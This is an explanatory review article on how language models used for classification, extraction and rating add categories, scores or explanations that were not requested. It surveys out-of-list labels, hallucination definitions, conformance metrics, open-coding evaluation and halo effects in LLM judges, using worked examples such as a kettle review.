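# Categories, dimensions and explanations that language models add without being asked

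## What counts as adding something the prompt did not ask for

Researchers and companies use large language models to turn text into data by sorting documents into fixed categories, rating them on fixed scales, or filling in a form with facts from each one. Sometimes the model adds something the user did not ask for: a category that was not on the list, a score on a scale nobody named, a form entry with no basis in the document, or an invented reason for its answer. Because the output usually goes into a table and then into counts and averages, an extra category or invented entry that nobody has read can change a result.

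Suppose an online shop's prompt asks a model to score each product review from 1 to 5 on price, quality and delivery, and to return only those three scores. One customer wrote, "The kettle came two days late, but it boils fast and feels solid." The model returns price 3, quality 4 and delivery 2. It also returns "trustworthiness: 4" and the reason "Delivery was late and the customer complains that the lid does not close." The customer mentioned neither the lid nor the price, so the 3 for price has no more basis than the complaint about the lid, although it looks like an ordinary score.

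### Codebooks, rubrics and schemas

A closed list is the complete set of labels or dimensions that a prompt allows. The list in the kettle example has three members. Real tasks often come with more guidance than a bare list. In the social sciences, that guidance is a codebook, which defines each category and states what it includes and excludes. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) adapts three political science codebooks for use with language models. One of them sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. Its entry for "riot" has a one-sentence definition, examples, and an exclusion that places clashes between students and the police under "violent political demonstration". Such details matter because projects define the same everyday word, such as "protest", differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States,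 includes rallies supporting a person or an issue, while CAMEO, another widely used scheme, excludes gatherings supporting a person or policy from its protest category.

For scores, the equivalent document is a rubric, which sets out the criteria for each score. The shop could write that a parcel one to three days late earns a 2 for delivery. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks texts. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) includes a typical judge prompt, which instructs the model to check a description of an image against a short closed list of labels, including invention, wrong reading and miscounting, and to reply only with the letter of the label it assigns.

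A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) label product reviews and buyer-seller messages at eBay. They ask for an object with two fields, one for the topic labels and one for a brief explanation of why those labels apply. The explanation is therefore requested in the eBay task, whereas the sentence about the lid is an addition in the kettle task. One can tell whether an explanation was requested only by reading the prompt, not from the explanation's wording.

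### Why a model can write any label

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) writes this probability as P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the step again. As part of that text, the closed list makes the listed labels more probable, but it removes nothing from the vocabulary, so after "delivery: 2" the model can still continue with "trustworthiness". Unlike a plain prompt, constrained decoding uses software to block tokens that would break a schema.

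The conventional classifiers that Kasliwal and Singh tested can only score the 112 topics on a fixed list. They turn a text into a list of numbers, h, and then compute a score between 0 and 1 for each topic i, σ(wᵢ·h), where wᵢ are the learned weights for that topic and σ squeezes the result into that range. The generative models in the same comparison write topic names as text, and occasionally they wrote a plausible name that was not among the 112, such as "shipping-issue". This freedom is useful when the marketplace adds a topic, because a generative model can write the new name without any change to its architecture, whereas engineers have to retrain the classifier's output layer.

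### Requested and supported

Every item in the output raises two independent questions: whether the user requested it and whether the source supports it. The kettle review has examples of all four combinations of answers.

| | The review supports it | The review does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user requested it** | delivery 2, quality 4 | price 3 |
| **The user did not request it** | "Delivery was late" | "the customer complains that the lid does not close" |

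The price score is a fabricated value, meaning a concrete entry in a requested field that nothing in the source supports. It is probably the most troublesome entry in the table because it has the right name, the right type and a permitted value. The remark about late delivery is true but still breaks the instruction, and it may crash a program that expects three numbers.

The table omits "Trustworthiness: 4" because, although the shop clearly did not request it, it is unclear whether the review supports it. The score could measure the seller's honesty, the reviewer's honesty or the kettle's reliability, and no rubric defines it. A score on an added dimension often can't be right or wrong until somebody defines the dimension.

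Halterman and Keith print a real output that mixes the cases. Their prompt included the instruction "Use only the provided labels" and a reminder to write no other text. In the news story, schoolboys at a demonstration met a paramilitary force, the Rangers, at a barricade, "which led to scuffles and firing". The model, Mistral-7B, gave a valid label, followed by an explanation that restated the story accurately enough. It then added a note that both the crowd and the Rangers had initiated the violence, which is not clear from the story. The extra text did not affect the data, because the researchers' script matched only the beginning of the output against the list of valid labels.

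In set notation, let R be the set of requested items and O the set of returned items. The additions are O ∖ R, everything in O that is not in R, and the omissions are R ∖ O. For the kettle:

- R = {price, quality, delivery}
- O = {price, quality, delivery, trustworthiness, reason}
- O ∖ R = {trustworthiness, reason}
- R ∖ O = ∅

If the model had left out the price, R ∖ O would contain one item. Leaving it out would arguably have been more accurate for this review, but the prompt had no escape option, which is a permitted value such as "insufficient evidence" that a model can use to decline to answer a field.

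Sorting tasks need a small adjustment. When a user supplies twelve event types and wants one of them back, the requested item is a single label, and the list sets which labels are allowed. A model that returns "riot", one of the twelve, has omitted nothing. If it returns a thirteenth type, it has filled the requested field with a label outside the list.

Neither set difference involves the review. A few lines of code can compute both without reading any source text, but they won't flag the invented price, because "price" belongs to both R and O. Each item therefore needs a separate check for support in the source. Matching words isn't enough for this check, because a supported value may not appear in the source. The score of 2 appears nowhere in the review, but it follows from "two days late" once a rubric connects lateness to scores.

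### How this relates to hallucination

Unsupported output is commonly called hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the standard definition, which is generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, such as a sentence about Chinese vaccine trials that the article never mentions. "The kettle arrived early" would be intrinsic, while a bare statement that the lid does not close would be extrinsic.

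*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses sets to express the distinction, one for the factual assertions in the input and one for those in the output. Extrinsic hallucinations are output assertions that go beyond the input. This definition resembles O ∖ R, but it compares the output with the contents of the source, whereas O ∖ R compares the output with the user's request. Readers who confuse the two comparisons can easily misread a reported error rate.

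Ji and colleagues also point out that extrinsic content, which the source does not support, may be correct and even helpful as background. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. This rule makes sense for data extraction, where a table meant to record what customers wrote is wrong if it records the facts instead.

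Authors disagree on whether a plain failure to follow instructions, such as the extra trustworthiness score, is also a hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts it as one, under the name "instruction inconsistency", and groups it under faithfulness with contradictions of the supplied text. In its example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that the capital of France is Paris. The argument for this usage is that the instruction is part of the input, so output that ignores it is unfaithful to the input. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach and includes missed requirements of format, length, subject or tone. In code generation, *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) has a category for models that solve a different task or drop a constraint without saying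 so.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, under which an output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false. The evaluator first chooses a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the state of a web page, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown. Ignoring an instruction while having the facts right is a separate error, which the paper summarises as "Correct beliefs, goal ignored". In the kettle example, with the review as the reference world, "the customer complains that the lid does not close" is false and therefore a hallucination. The bare claim "the lid does not close" would be unknown, and the paper does not automatically treat unknown claims as hallucinations. The extra score would not be a hallucination merely because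 it was extra.

Other authors use even narrower definitions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for confident incorrect answers and finds that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it that way. In their literature review, Chaturvedi and colleagues list "accurate but unresponsive" output as a recurring type of hallucination. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of hallucination as output without support in the input, the retrieved context or the world.

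The narrower usage seems better for structured output, mainly because one of the two failures can become less common while the other becomes more common, and a single hallucination rate that pools them could then stay flat. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that training LLaMA-7B on instruction-following data made it less faithful to the text it was given, and that training Vicuna-7B further on tasks that require such faithfulness made it worse at following instructions. Both models are small and old, so the size of the effect in them is weak evidence of its size in current models.

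### Tasks that forbid new categories and tasks that invite them

Adding an item is a fault only if the prompt supplied a list to choose from. Qualitative researchers call assigning passages of text to categories "coding", and they distinguish two kinds. In deductive coding, the coder applies the categories in a supplied codebook. In inductive coding, the coder develops categories from the material, so a category that nobody named in advance is the desired result.

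Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, had eight models both write codebooks and apply them. For each of six themes, every model read the same 15 workplace interviews and wrote its own codebook. The codebooks differed a good deal, with average sizes from 15 to 25 subcodes depending on the model, and the researchers do not claim that any of them is the correct one. The models then coded the full set of interviews, 13,166 passages, with their own codebook and with a shared one. During coding, the pipeline discarded any identifier that was not in the codebook, so proposing a new category, which had been part of the first task, was now an error.

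Even in the inductive stage, where the task was to invent categories, the prompt allowed at most six, with five subcodes each. It also ruled out extra catch-all categories, since the pipeline supplied its own for relevant content that fitted nowhere else. A seventh category would therefore have been something the prompt did not ask for.

Tolerance for unsupported content also varies with the task. Xu and colleagues count "baseless information" as an error only where the task requires strict adherence to the given text, and exempt tasks that call for new information. Ji and colleagues observe that researchers tolerate very little unsupported content in summaries but more in open-ended conversation, where engaging the user is also a goal.

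Even a detailed codebook can leave it unclear what the user requested. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for statements by politicians after European summits, with categories such as credit-claiming and blame-shifting. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who worked from the published document reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that some of the category boundaries depended on conventions that the original team had learned in training and discussion but never fully wrote down. A model has to decide such cases by some criterion, and the codebook does not contain the one the researchers had in mind. Tai and Li therefore check the written rule before blaming the model. They revise the codebook if clearer wording would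 settle the case, but if that would take a new substantive criterion, they record the disagreement and leave the wording unchanged.

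## Labels and relations that are not on the list

Even when the prompt contains a complete list of labels, a model sometimes returns one that is not on it. Kasliwal and Singh inspected the out-of-list labels their eBay models produced and found mostly plausible topic names for a marketplace, such as "shipping-label" and "return-issue". A person skimming a long column of results would probably miss them.

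### How an out-of-list label arises

Some of these labels recombine words from the taxonomy. The eBay topic headings include "Shipping & Delivery" and "Item Issues", and the invented label "shipping-issue" combines a word from each.

Halterman and Keith give a more elaborate example from their largest codebook, which has 142 categories for statements in party manifestos. Many of its labels consist of a topic followed by "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE". A Canadian party had promised immediate permanent residency to new spouses, and the human coders labeled the promise "MINORITY GROUPS". Mistral-7B returned "IMMEDIATE PERMANENT RESIDENCY FOR NEW-SPOUSES POSITIVE", which combines the codebook's label format with words from the manifesto and is so specific that it might fit only one sentence in the whole collection.

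Models also merge labels from the list. Asked to pick one for a promise of more financial support for poor university students, Mistral-7B answered "WELFARE POSITIVE (or EDUCATION POSITIVE" and added that the choice depended on the party's focus. The codebook settles this case because its welfare category explicitly excludes education.

Other out-of-list labels paraphrase a permitted one. This is common when the label names a relation between two things, such as "locatedIn", which links a study area to a river basin in *LEC-KG* (2026). That paper describes a system that extracts facts from documents about the Sustainable Development Goals, and it attributes the system's occasional out-of-list relations to paraphrase. The system's permitted relations also depend on the type of statement, so a name that is valid for a statement about place may be invalid for one about cause. *pro-team at LLMs4OL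 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026), an entry in a competition on extracting concept hierarchies from text, gives "type of" and "category of" as typical paraphrases. The prompt included an instruction to rewrite both as "is-a".

A model can also use a label from a different list. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) assigns jobs in online résumés to the 1,016 codes of an American occupational classification. Some of the invalid codes the models produced may come from older versions of the classification, while others never existed. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) describes a similar problem in small models trained on several datasets at once, each with its own set of relations. The models still used labels from outside the current list even when the prompt gave that list in full, which the paper attributes to interference between the sets learned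 in training.

Automatically separating harmless respellings from harmful changes of category is difficult. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026), a study of object labels for images, tried to sort 771 out-of-list labels into synonyms, finer-grained names and names of something else, such as a helmet or a plate. The main LLM judge's agreement with human labels was only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.6 in advance, so they did not report the three-way split. Agreement rose to between 0.65 and 0.80 when they only separated names for the annotated object from names for a different one, but they chose that division after the first had failed and tested it on 37 labels.

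### How often fine-tuned models leave the list

The eBay study has one of the clearest counts of labels that are not on the list. Kasliwal and Singh had GPT-4o label buyer-seller conversations using a list of 112 topics, and revised the prompt over several rounds while domain experts audited the labels. They then trained three smaller models, with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 135,000 messages from 25,000 conversations. For each message, the model received the thread up to that point and generated the topics that applied. The test set had 39,172 examples.

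| Model size | Examples with an out-of-list label | Share of examples | Distinct invented labels | Distinct invented labels ÷ 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 42 | 0.11% | 22 | 19.6% |
| 4 billion | 54 | 0.14% | 17 | 15.2% |
| 8 billion | 100 | 0.26% | 29 | 25.9% |

These rates are low, and ordinary mistakes were far more common. The 8-billion-parameter model had a macro-F1 of only 0.54 on the conversations, measured against GPT-4o's labels. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that gives every topic equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Most of the model's errors were therefore wrong choices among the 112 permitted topics or topics it failed to assign.

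The largest of the three models was the most accurate and also gave the most answers that were not on the list. This is weak evidence for a general effect of size, because the difference between 42 and 54 could easily be chance and the study reports only one trained model of each size.

Kasliwal and Singh call the last column of the table the "OOV label rate", for "out-of-vocabulary". The 25.9% in that column is 29 distinct invented names divided by 112 real ones. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's labels were invented, because it doesn't depend on how often the model used each invented name. The invented share of the model's vocabulary would count the invented names in the denominator too, giving 29/141, or 20.6%, if the model used every real name at least once.

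The number of distinct names still matters for a chart with one row per topic, because the 8-billion model would add 29 rows with three or four messages each on average. Kasliwal and Singh map such labels to the nearest real topic or discard them before passing the data to other software.

### Long lists, and lists the model cannot see

Halterman and Keith's experiments are early evidence on small models that had not been trained on the codebook they were given. They compared four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and put the entire codebook into the prompt, followed by the document. They used three codebooks: the twelve-category one on violence in Pakistan, an eight-category one on protests in the United States, and the 3,910-word one for manifestos.

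Their "legal labels" test checks whether any valid label appears in the output. Three of the four models did well on it with the Pakistani codebook. The fourth, OLMo-7B, did so poorly on the early tests that the researchers dropped it. The test is lenient, since an answer that names two valid labels passes. Searching for labels in longer text can also pick the wrong one. When Mistral-7B wrote "COUNTER PROTEST", for example, the script recorded "PROTEST".

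The two researchers read samples of Mistral-7B's outputs to see what the script had missed, and sorted them into six groups. One group, non-compliance, covered invented labels and answers with more than one label. It excluded unrequested explanations because the model added one almost every time. Non-compliance was 0% of 24 outputs for the Pakistani codebook, 2% of 50 for the protest codebook and 45% of 62 for the manifestos.

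The 45% is about 28 of the 62 outputs, and it does not separate outputs with an invented label from those with two real ones. The 62 outputs covered 50 different categories, so rare categories weighed much more heavily than they would in an ordinary batch of manifesto sentences. Even taken at face value, the contrast can't be attributed to the length of the list alone, because the manifesto passages were often sentence fragments, with a median of 16 words, and the formulaic label names are easy to imitate.

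The Pakistani sample also shows that an answer can follow the label list and still be wrong. Every answer contained a single valid label, but only 38% were correct, and the researchers found a mistake of meaning or reasoning in half of the outputs. Halterman and Keith's other tests, which swap label names or add exclusion rules, examine such errors.

Newer and much larger models still produce invalid codes when the list is very long and they have to recall it from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on linking phrases in medical text to numerical codes in SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with hundreds of thousands of concepts. When the models could not look codes up, 18% to 54% of their codes were invalid, depending on the model and the setting. Abbreviations for blood tests,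 such as MCH and RDW, accounted for many of the invalid codes. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it. In most settings this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invalid codes, so software can reject nearly all of them without consulting the vocabulary.

Supplying candidates in the prompt can reduce invented labels. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) gave 33 models the results of a search engine for primary-care codes and asked them to choose. Invented codes fell to nearly zero in most models, and most models also chose only codes from the search results. Keeping to the search results is a stricter test than avoiding invented codes, because a real code may not be among the candidates.

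Something similar happens with emotion labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) compared a prompt that listed 28 permitted emotions with one that only asked for an emotion word. Far fewer answers fell outside the 28 when the model had the list. The researchers read some of the unmatched answers and concluded that they were not simply failures to recognise an emotion. A model that answers "frustration" where the list has "annoyance" may have understood the text correctly.

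Seeing the list therefore helps even when its length stays the same, as in the emotion study. It is harder to tell how much length matters by itself. The search engine in the primary-care study, for example, made the list both visible and short.

Models can return labels that are not on the list even when the prompt includes a short list and tells them to use it. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematical web pages for training models, instructed a model to sort documents into seven topics "from this list only". The model occasionally returned an eighth, even though one of the seven was "Other". *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand implied meaning, reports that labels outside a fixed emotion list were frequent even under explicit instructions, but gives no rate.

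The Pakistani codebook has a catch-all category for texts that fit nowhere else, and Tai and Li report that it accounts for 6.5% of the collection. In Halterman and Keith's results, Mistral-7B identified only 28% of the stories that belonged in this category, and only 20% of the stories it put there were correct. A model that rarely recognises such texts will tend to assign them to a specific category instead, and counts of out-of-list labels do not include that error.

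### Measuring conformance in relation extraction

Researchers who turn reports into databases often store each fact as a triplet (s, p, o), where s is the subject, p the relation and o the object. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, measure how well a model keeps to a list of relations. Let T be the set of triplets the model returns and L the set of permitted relations. The conformance rate is the share of triplets whose relation is on the list:

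OC = |{(s, p, o) ∈ T : p ∈ L}| / |T|

OC stands for "ontology conformance", an ontology being the list of relations together with a list of the kinds of thing they connect. The relation hallucination rate is the share of triplets whose relation is not on the list:

RH = |{(s, p, o) ∈ T : p ∉ L}| / |T| = 1 − OC

The same formula works for ordinary classification, with labels in place of triplets, but the unit of counting has to be clear. Kasliwal and Singh count messages with at least one out-of-list label, whereas OC counts individual items, so the two can differ when a message has several topics.

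Wesslund and colleagues illustrate the definition with a sentence saying that net cash was SEK 27.1 billion and was "largely driven by investing activities". The permitted relations in the example are "reports_metric" and "has_value". Suppose a model returns these two triplets:

- (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.1 bn)
- (Net cash, driven_by, investing activities)

The text supports both triplets, but "driven_by" is not on the list, so OC is 1/2. If the model leaves out the second triplet, OC rises to 1 and the database loses a true fact. OC is also 1 if the model expresses that fact with a permitted relation and returns (Net cash, has_value, investing activities), which makes no sense. It stays at 1 if the model gets the amount wrong and writes SEK 27.2 billion.

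"Relation hallucination" is thus an awkward name for the "driven_by" triplet, because the triplet is supported but not requested, in the terms of the kettle example. A high RH can mean that the model ignores instructions or that the list lacks a relation needed to describe the documents. Someone has to read the rejected triplets to find out which.

The experiment used all of Volvo's 2024 annual report and the first 25% of the text of Elekta's 2022/2023 annual report. The researchers cut the text into blocks of five sentences and gave each block to a model with the full ontology and some worked examples. They compared two ways of making the list of relations. In the first, they wrote one list by hand from the Volvo report and used it for both companies. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a separate list for each report before the extraction, going through the report block by block and proposing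 any relation that the current list lacked.

| Report | Model | Conformance, hand-made list | Conformance, model-built list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Volvo | Llama 4 Maverick | 92.7% | 100% |
| Elekta | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Elekta | Llama 4 Maverick | 89.4% | 100% |

Llama 4 Maverick used relations outside the hand-made list more often on the Elekta report, as one would expect with a list written for another company. Gemini 2.5 Flash used only listed relations throughout, so a poorly fitting list does not by itself produce out-of-list relations. Gemini may have left out facts as a result, but Wesslund and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of the facts in the text that a model captures. They note that a very cautious extractor can score well on their metrics while omitting many valid triplets.

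The 100% scores in the last column are partly a product of the method. When a model builds the list from the same sentences the list will be applied to, it is likely to include a relation such as "driven_by", which then no longer counts as an error. Wesslund and colleagues also credit the smaller size of the model-built lists, which left fewer near-synonyms to choose between. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The approach also has a drawback for a database that covers many companies, since two reports with different sets of relations are hard to compare.

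A strict list can also exclude everything a user is looking for. The competition entry mentioned earlier, described in *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse*, limited its model to six relations, such as "is-a" and "part of", because hierarchical relations dominated the training data and the developers wanted to keep the model from inventing others. The competition also scored relations outside the hierarchy, where the system's F1 was exactly 0. The paper gives the prompt as one cause, since it didn't allow the model to use such relations. The developers had not counted how many of these relations the correct answers contained, so they could not say how much of the failure was due to the benchmark.

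### When new codes are the aim

Open coding, also called inductive coding, has no preset list of codes, so a conformance rate is meaningless. Researchers still need to know which of the new codes are good.

People can judge each code against the text. DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, did this with the transcript of a one-hour discussion among four medical students. Three human coders agreed on 49 codes. GPT-4o, asked for one to three codes for each of 48 excerpts, produced 137. Two of the human coders then compared the two sets:

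| Judgment of GPT-4o's code | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a human code | 43 | 31.4% |
| Reasonable alternative that the text supports | 36 | 26.3% |
| Not reasonable: illogical or without support in the text | 58 | 42.3% |

The 36 reasonable alternatives are the reason to use a model here, because the human coders had not thought of them. But GPT-4o also produced 58 codes that someone had to read and reject, and it missed 21 of the 49 human codes. The raters had helped write the human codebook, so their judgments of what was reasonable were not independent of it.

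GPT-4o did better with the finished human codebook. The researchers asked it a separate yes-or-no question about each pair of excerpt and code, so it could not add labels that were not on the list. The average kappa was 0.71, but the human coders judged 57 of the 151 times it applied a code to be inappropriate.

This seems to conflict with a suggestion by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, that generative models are built for open-ended writing and are less suited to a fixed codebook. They had models sort medical students' questions to a simulated patient into twelve codes. On the most frequent code, a small BERT classifier reached a kappa of 0.90 and GPT-4o reached 0.75. But Li and colleagues had trained the classifier on labelled examples, while GPT-4o had only the prompt. When Kasliwal and Singh trained both kinds of model on the same conversations,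 even their smallest generative model beat the classifiers. Training may therefore explain more of Li and colleagues' result than architecture does.

Judging codes one at a time is slow. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, propose comparing coders with one another instead. Their software pools the codes of all coders, human and machine, and merges those that mean nearly the same thing, such as "User Feedback" and "Feedback from User". It then calculates four figures for each coder:

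- **Coverage** is how much of the pooled set the coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found.
- **Overlap** is a similar figure, calculated after removing the coder's own contribution from the pool.
- **Novelty** is how much of the pooled set only this coder found.
- **Divergence** is the distance between the coder's distribution of codes and everyone else's.

For divergence they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the coder's distribution, Q the others' and M the average of the two, then

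JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i))

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no code in common. If one coder divides the weight equally between codes a and b, and the others divide theirs equally between b and c, the divergence is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested the figures on 127 messages from an online community for physics teachers, using four human coders and four machine coders. They then replaced one of the machine coders with deliberately bad versions. One had instructions to produce far too many codes. Its coverage, overlap and novelty rose, with novelty reaching 68.1%, while its divergence rose only slightly, from 64.9% to 67.3%. Another received the normal instructions but an unrelated, AI-generated conversation. Its coverage fell to 35.6% and its overlap to 15.6%, while its divergence rose to 75.7%.

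High novelty alone is therefore a poor sign of quality, because a coder can raise it just by writing more codes. High divergence combined with low coverage and overlap is a better warning that the codes have little to do with the data. Even that combination is ambiguous, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a coder from a different intellectual tradition may also diverge from the group and have something useful to add. The test was also easy, since a coder working from the wrong conversation is much simpler to spot than one that reads the right conversation and occasionally invents a code.

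The figures also describe a coder's whole set of codes, so they don't identify the 36 useful alternatives among GPT-4o's 137. They don't compare any code with the passage it came from, either. All four machine coders in the experiment were the same model with different prompts. If that model tends to invent a particular code, several of the coders may produce it, and the software would then count it as overlap.

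## Extra dimensions and unstated criteria in ratings

A model that rates texts can add a score the user didn't request, such as the "trustworthiness: 4" in the kettle example. A script can catch this. The model can also return exactly the requested scores but base them on a criterion of its own, which is much harder to find because the output looks valid.

### An extra score can reverse a ranking

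Suppose the shop rates two products on price, quality and delivery and ranks them by their mean score. For product A, the model also returns a score for design.

| Product | Price | Quality | Delivery | Mean of the three | Added design score | Mean of everything returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 | 3.75 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | none | 3.67 |

Product B should win, since it ties with A on price and quality and beats it on delivery, but the added 5 puts A ahead. When a model adds a score s to k scores whose mean is m, the mean changes by (s − m)/(k + 1). A's mean therefore rises by (5 − 3.33)/4, or about 0.42, which is more than B's lead of 0.33. With twenty requested dimensions, the same addition would raise the mean by only 0.08.

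The 5 may be a fair judgment of A's design, but the comparison is unfair because B has no design score. If the model had scored both, B would have needed a design score above 4 to stay ahead. The shop would then have ranked its products partly on design, which it never decided to measure.

The reversal also depends on software that averages every number it receives. A script that reads only the three named fields would still rank B first. But that script would not help if the model raised A's scores for price and quality from 4 to 5 because of A's good design. A's mean would then be 4.00, and the script would accept all three scores because each is a permitted value in a requested field.

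### One impression in several scores

Educational researchers call it a halo effect when a rater's general impression of a work affects the scores for its separate qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a pattern of this kind in GPT-4o, which scored chatbot answers on five qualities. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in its scores for correctness, completeness and style. The loadings, which are roughly the correlations between each score and the factor, were between 0.80 and 0.84.

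Correlated scores are weak evidence that a rating model confuses criteria, though, because a model that gets its facts right often writes complete and readable answers too. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a better test in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and examined how the models' ratings changed. They concluded that the models confused criteria, even after the researchers had tidied up overlapping definitions from earlier work.

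In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 models that scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. The measure is the correlation among the five scores after removing the effects of the essay's overall level and the judge's strictness. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the model. Asking for each competency in a separate call roughly halved the median across six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16.

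Human raters have the same problem. When Sunkavalli compared models with two trained raters on the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater. Sunkavalli ran this check after a planned comparison on different essays had suggested the opposite, and therefore considers the question unresolved. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that correctness scores correlate at 0.94 with overall helpfulness scores in one widely used set of human ratings. A judge that distinguished the two would look inaccurate when compared with those ratings.

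When a judge returns an overall verdict along with its criterion scores, one can calculate how much of the verdict the scores explain. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this "schematic adherence". *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula. If oᵢ is the overall verdict on text i and fᵢ₁, …, fᵢₖ are its criterion scores, the basic regression is

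oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

A second regression adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Each regression has an R², the share of the variation in verdicts that it explains, and schematic adherence is the larger of the two. Schematic adherence ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

The paper attributes the unexplained variance to factors outside the rubric, but some of it may be noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the run with nothing changed. The outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) differed between the runs on 21.2% of prompts. A high R² also doesn't prove that the model followed the rubric. If A's attractive design, which isn't in the rubric, raises its price, quality and overall scores together, the criterion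 scores will still explain the verdict very well.

### Testing whether a model follows the written definition

Halterman and Keith designed three tests of whether a model applies a codebook's definitions or the meanings it already associates with the labels. They ran the tests with the twelve-category Pakistani codebook on two small models, Mistral-7B-v0.2 (December 2023) and Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024).

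The exclusion test adds an arbitrary rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. It also adds the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the news story. Each story appears in four versions, with and without the rule and with and without the sentence, and only the version with both should lose its label. A model passes if it gets all four right. A model that fails has either overlooked the rule or applied it where it did not belong. The scoring is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each version right would pass only 66% of the time.

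The neutral-label test keeps the definitions the same but replaces names such as "riot" with labels such as "LABEL 1". If accuracy falls, the model had been getting some of its information from the names. That isn't necessarily a fault, because names and definitions usually agree, and people would probably also find "LABEL 7" harder to use.

The swapped-label test pairs labels with definitions that conflict with their familiar meanings. For example, the prompt might define "riot" as an assassination, so the correct answer for a story about an assassination is "riot". A drop in accuracy on this test is more worrying, because it suggests that a word's familiar meaning can override the definition in the prompt.

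Both models did poorly on the exclusion test, and both were less accurate with neutral or swapped labels than with the original ones. In a further experiment, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.29 when the codebook contained only the label names. Adding the one-sentence definitions lowered it to 0.20, but the complete codebook, with its clarifications and examples, raised it to 0.53. In another case, the model labelled a demonstration as a "rally", apparently because that word appeared in the first sentence of the article. These results are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how current models behave.

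### Reversing the criterion

A judge that applies a criterion should change its verdict when the criterion is reversed. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria written by clinicians. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions. Mistral-7B rewrote each criterion to reverse its meaning, and the researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then decided whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

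| Judge's two verdicts | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not satisfied" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

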